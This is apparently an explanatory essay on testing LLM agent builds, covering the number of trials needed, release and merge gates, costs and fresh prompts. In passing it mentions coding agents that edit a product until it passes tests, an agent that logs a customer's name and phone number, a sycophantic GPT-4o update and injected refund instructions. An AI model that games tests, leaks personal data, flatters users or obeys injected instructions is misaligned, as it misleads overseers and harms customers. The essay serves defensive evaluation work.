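The amount of testing that can be worthwhile also has an upper limit. Under the best plan, testing never costs more than accepting everything or rejecting everything without testing, whichever is cheaper. *Bayesian reliability acceptance sampling plans for competing risks data under interval censoring* (2025) derives this limit for factory lots. Here, blocking every candidate would cost $1,800 on average in false alarms, so the limit is about 12,500 trials.

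These figures assume independent prompts and a judge that catches every unsafe response. If the judge misses one in ten, the team needs about 1,670 trials for the same odds. If each group of ten prompts comes from one template, with a correlation of 0.1 within groups, Kaur's correction raises the number of trials needed from 1,500 to 2,850.

#### When the count is inconclusive

Running another 1,500 trials costs about $215. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which studies when a language-model agent should ask a person for help, gives a rule that can be used to decide whether to run them. The agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of a mistake. If running more trials takes the place of asking, the team should release without more trials only when it is at least 99.6% sure that the build is good, and block without more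 trials only when it is at least 89% sure that the build is bad.

| Confirmed failures in 1,500 trials | Chance that the build is bad | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | Under 0.2% | Release |
| 5 | 1.5% | Run 1,500 more |
| 6 | 13% | Run 1,500 more |
| 7 | 60% | Run 1,500 more |
| 8 or more | 94% or higher | Block |

After the extra trials, the team adds the two failure counts and releases the build only if the total is no more than 11 in 3,000 trials. This lowers the chance of a false alarm from 0.44% to 0.02% and the chance of a false pass from 0.27% to 0.09%. Builds with a 0.1% or 1% failure rate need the extra trials less than 2% of the time. A build with a 0.5% failure rate, which the team has called neither acceptable nor unacceptable, passes about 22% of the time.

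A confirmed severe action, such as sending money to a stranger, should hold the release whatever the count.

#### The weekly bill

| Item | Amount per week | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merge trials | 5,000 | $150 |
| Release trials | 1,500 | $45 |
| Checking the judge's false flags | About 30 flags, just over an hour | $170 |
| Writing and reviewing new prompts | Four hours, assumed | $600 |
| Expected cost of the gates' mistakes and extra trials | | About $50 |

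The total is about $1,000 a week, and more than three-quarters of that is for people's time. An agent that takes many steps per task could cost far more than three cents a trial, so the team should measure its own cost per trial before choosing a plan.

### Fresh prompts at release

The calculation assumes that each week's prompts are new to the developers. If they see which prompts failed and edit the product until those pass, the higher score will overstate how much safer the product has become. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that a test set can never be a true test set again once its results have influenced the developer.

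Even a bare pass or fail reveals something. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how much larger a test set has to be to compensate. Estimating a pass rate to within a margin ε, with a chance δ of being wrong, takes

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

examples. For a margin of five percentage points and a 0.01% chance of error, that is about 1,840. Testing 32 builds without telling the developers the results means dividing δ by 32, which raises the number to about 2,540. If the developers see every pass or fail, 32 results can arrive in 2³² different sequences, each of which could lead them to a different build. Dividing δ by 2³² gives 6,279 examples. For a margin of one point, the number is 156,955.

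At 20 merges a day, developers would use up 32 evaluations in less than two days, while weekly releases would take more than seven months to use them up. This is a strong reason to keep separate prompts for the release gate. The calculation covers the worst case, in which developers exploit every result, and according to the textbook, such guarantees may be too conservative. But coding agents that repeatedly edit a product until it passes could come closer to the worst case than people do.

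Google's *Run evaluations*, a guide for web developers, recommends a "final exam" for each release candidate, with 1,000 inputs drawn at random from a large pool that the developers haven't seen. If the score falls below target, the team shouldn't deploy. Google suggests using a language model to generate the pool, but generated prompts may resemble one another and so provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. After each release, the team can move the used prompts into the merge suite and add new ones to the pool.

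To find out which change caused a regression, the team should still run the old and new builds on the same prompts.

### Where the hard gate belongs

Practitioners disagree about which checks should be able to stop a build, and when.

The blog post *Put Your Agent Evals in CI or Stop Calling Them Evals* argues for gating every change, saying that "if your agent's quality checks cannot block a merge, they are decorative". A score that someone reads after deployment can explain a failure but can't prevent it. AWS also advises running automated tests on every code and configuration change.

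Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* recommends 20 to 50 real tasks as a merge check on changes to a coding agent's instructions. In its example, a developer shortens the instructions and removes a line that bans logging customers' data. The line looks redundant because a script already searches for fields marked as personal. But the agent logs a free-text field containing a customer's name and phone number, which the script misses. The merge check catches the problem, so the developer learns immediately which edit was responsible. With a release gate, the cause could be any of 100 changes. Finding it by repeatedly halving the set of changes would take about seven runs of 1,500 trials, or about $1,500.

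The weakness of this approach is that it commonly requires every test to pass. Google expects a 100% pass rate on a merge suite of about 30 inputs, only six of which are adversarial. A build that fails 10% of attacks would pass all six about 53% of the time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defends small suites for early development, when each change tends to have a large effect, and says that mature agents may need larger ones. Small merge suites are therefore useful for catching large regressions but can't show that a build is safe enough to release.

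Block, a financial technology company, runs no live language-model tests in continuous integration. Its *Testing Pyramid for AI Agents* calls them too expensive, too slow and too flaky. Staff run benchmarks on demand, and merge checks use invented or recorded model responses. Those merge checks give the same result every time, so a failure reliably points to Block's own code. But a recording can't show how the model would respond to a new prompt, and prompt edits are a common cause of regressions. Expense is also a weak objection for a small suite, since 50 trials in the worked design cost $1.50.

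Whether flakiness is a problem depends on how the gate uses the results. *evals are not flaky tests* (t0yv0, 2025) argues that each result helps to estimate an unknown rate, so a team should neither expect every test to pass nor retry the ones that fail. The post recommends combining results from more trials and testing only as often as the team can afford, but doubts that automatically finding the change that caused a regression would be practical.

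This argument against retries and all-pass rules is sound, but it doesn't rule out a hard gate that counts failures, such as the merge gate in the worked design. That gate's false-alarm rate is low enough for developers to take a red result seriously.

Blocking only at release avoids testing changes that never ship and concentrates trials where a mistake would do the most harm. Hamel, in *AI Evals*, weighs the cost of each test against how much it still reveals and how much harm it could prevent. An expensive judge that checks whether a legal assistant discloses confidential information should run before each release, even if the assistant currently passes every case. Cheap code checks can run on every change. Herzig and colleagues' results also support leaving some tests until later. But in the worked design, if nothing blocked merges, about 39% of weekly releases would contain a large regression,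 causing delays that cost about $790 a week. The merge gate reduces the total to about $190 a week, including the cost of its trials.

Other teams rely more on staged rollout and monitoring, because real customers behave in ways that no test suite anticipates. A staged rollout can also justify a less demanding gate. If releasing to a few customers first cuts the cost of a false pass from $50,000 to $5,000, the cheapest release plan in the table uses 500 trials instead of 1,000.

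Monitoring is a poor substitute for a gate when failures are rare or hard to notice. If one request in 1,000 is an attack and the build fails on 1% of them, an early rollout would produce one failure per 100,000 requests on average. User reports can also be ambiguous. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Three changes had affected different users at different times, and the company didn't fix the last one until April 20. OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o update after positive results from users in an early trial.

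The strongest design combines two or more of these methods. Code checks and a small model suite can block merges, a larger fresh sample can block releases, and a gradual rollout can limit the damage from failures that the checks miss.

### When a cost calculation fails

The formula can set too lenient a threshold for catastrophic harms. If a false pass cost $1 billion instead of $50,000 and nothing else in the worked design changed, the formula would still allow one failure in 1,500 trials. This is because it compares a 1% failure rate with a 0.1% rate, and one failure is good evidence for the lower rate. But if each failure could kill people, a 0.1% rate is also unacceptable.

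Lowering both harm rates soon makes testing impractical. Kaur considers a regulator who treats an unsafe release as 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator needs 915 trials without a failure to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from half that rate, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from half that rate. If no one can run more than 100,000 trials, then for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a run without failures can't halve the odds that the model is unsafe.

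Kaur argues that evaluators should then stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. A judge that also counts near misses could help by making the measured event more common. Expert attacks that reliably break unsafe models but rarely break safe ones could also help. A release team may find it easier to remove a dangerous tool from the agent than to prove that the agent will never misuse it.

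An unknown attack rate makes the expected cost of attacks uncertain. If an injection succeeds 1% of the time and each success costs $500, ten attacks a week would cost $50 on average and 10,000 would cost $50,000. With that thousandfold difference, the number of failures the release gate should allow would differ by three. The attack rate also depends on the product's weaknesses, because attackers will repeat and share a method that works, so last month's count may be a poor predictor of next month's.

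The share of bad builds can be just as uncertain after a team switches to a new model. If half of the new builds are bad instead of 10%, the team should allow four failures in 1,500 trials rather than five. It can calculate the threshold for several plausible shares and use the strictest.

The result also depends on whose losses the team counts. A team that counts only the company's refunds and lost sales will tolerate more harm to customers than one that also counts customers' losses.

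When the team can't estimate the cost of a false pass, it may be able to limit that cost. If the payment system stops all automatic refunds once they total $1,000 in a week, injected refund instructions can't cost more than $1,000 a week, however many attacks arrive.
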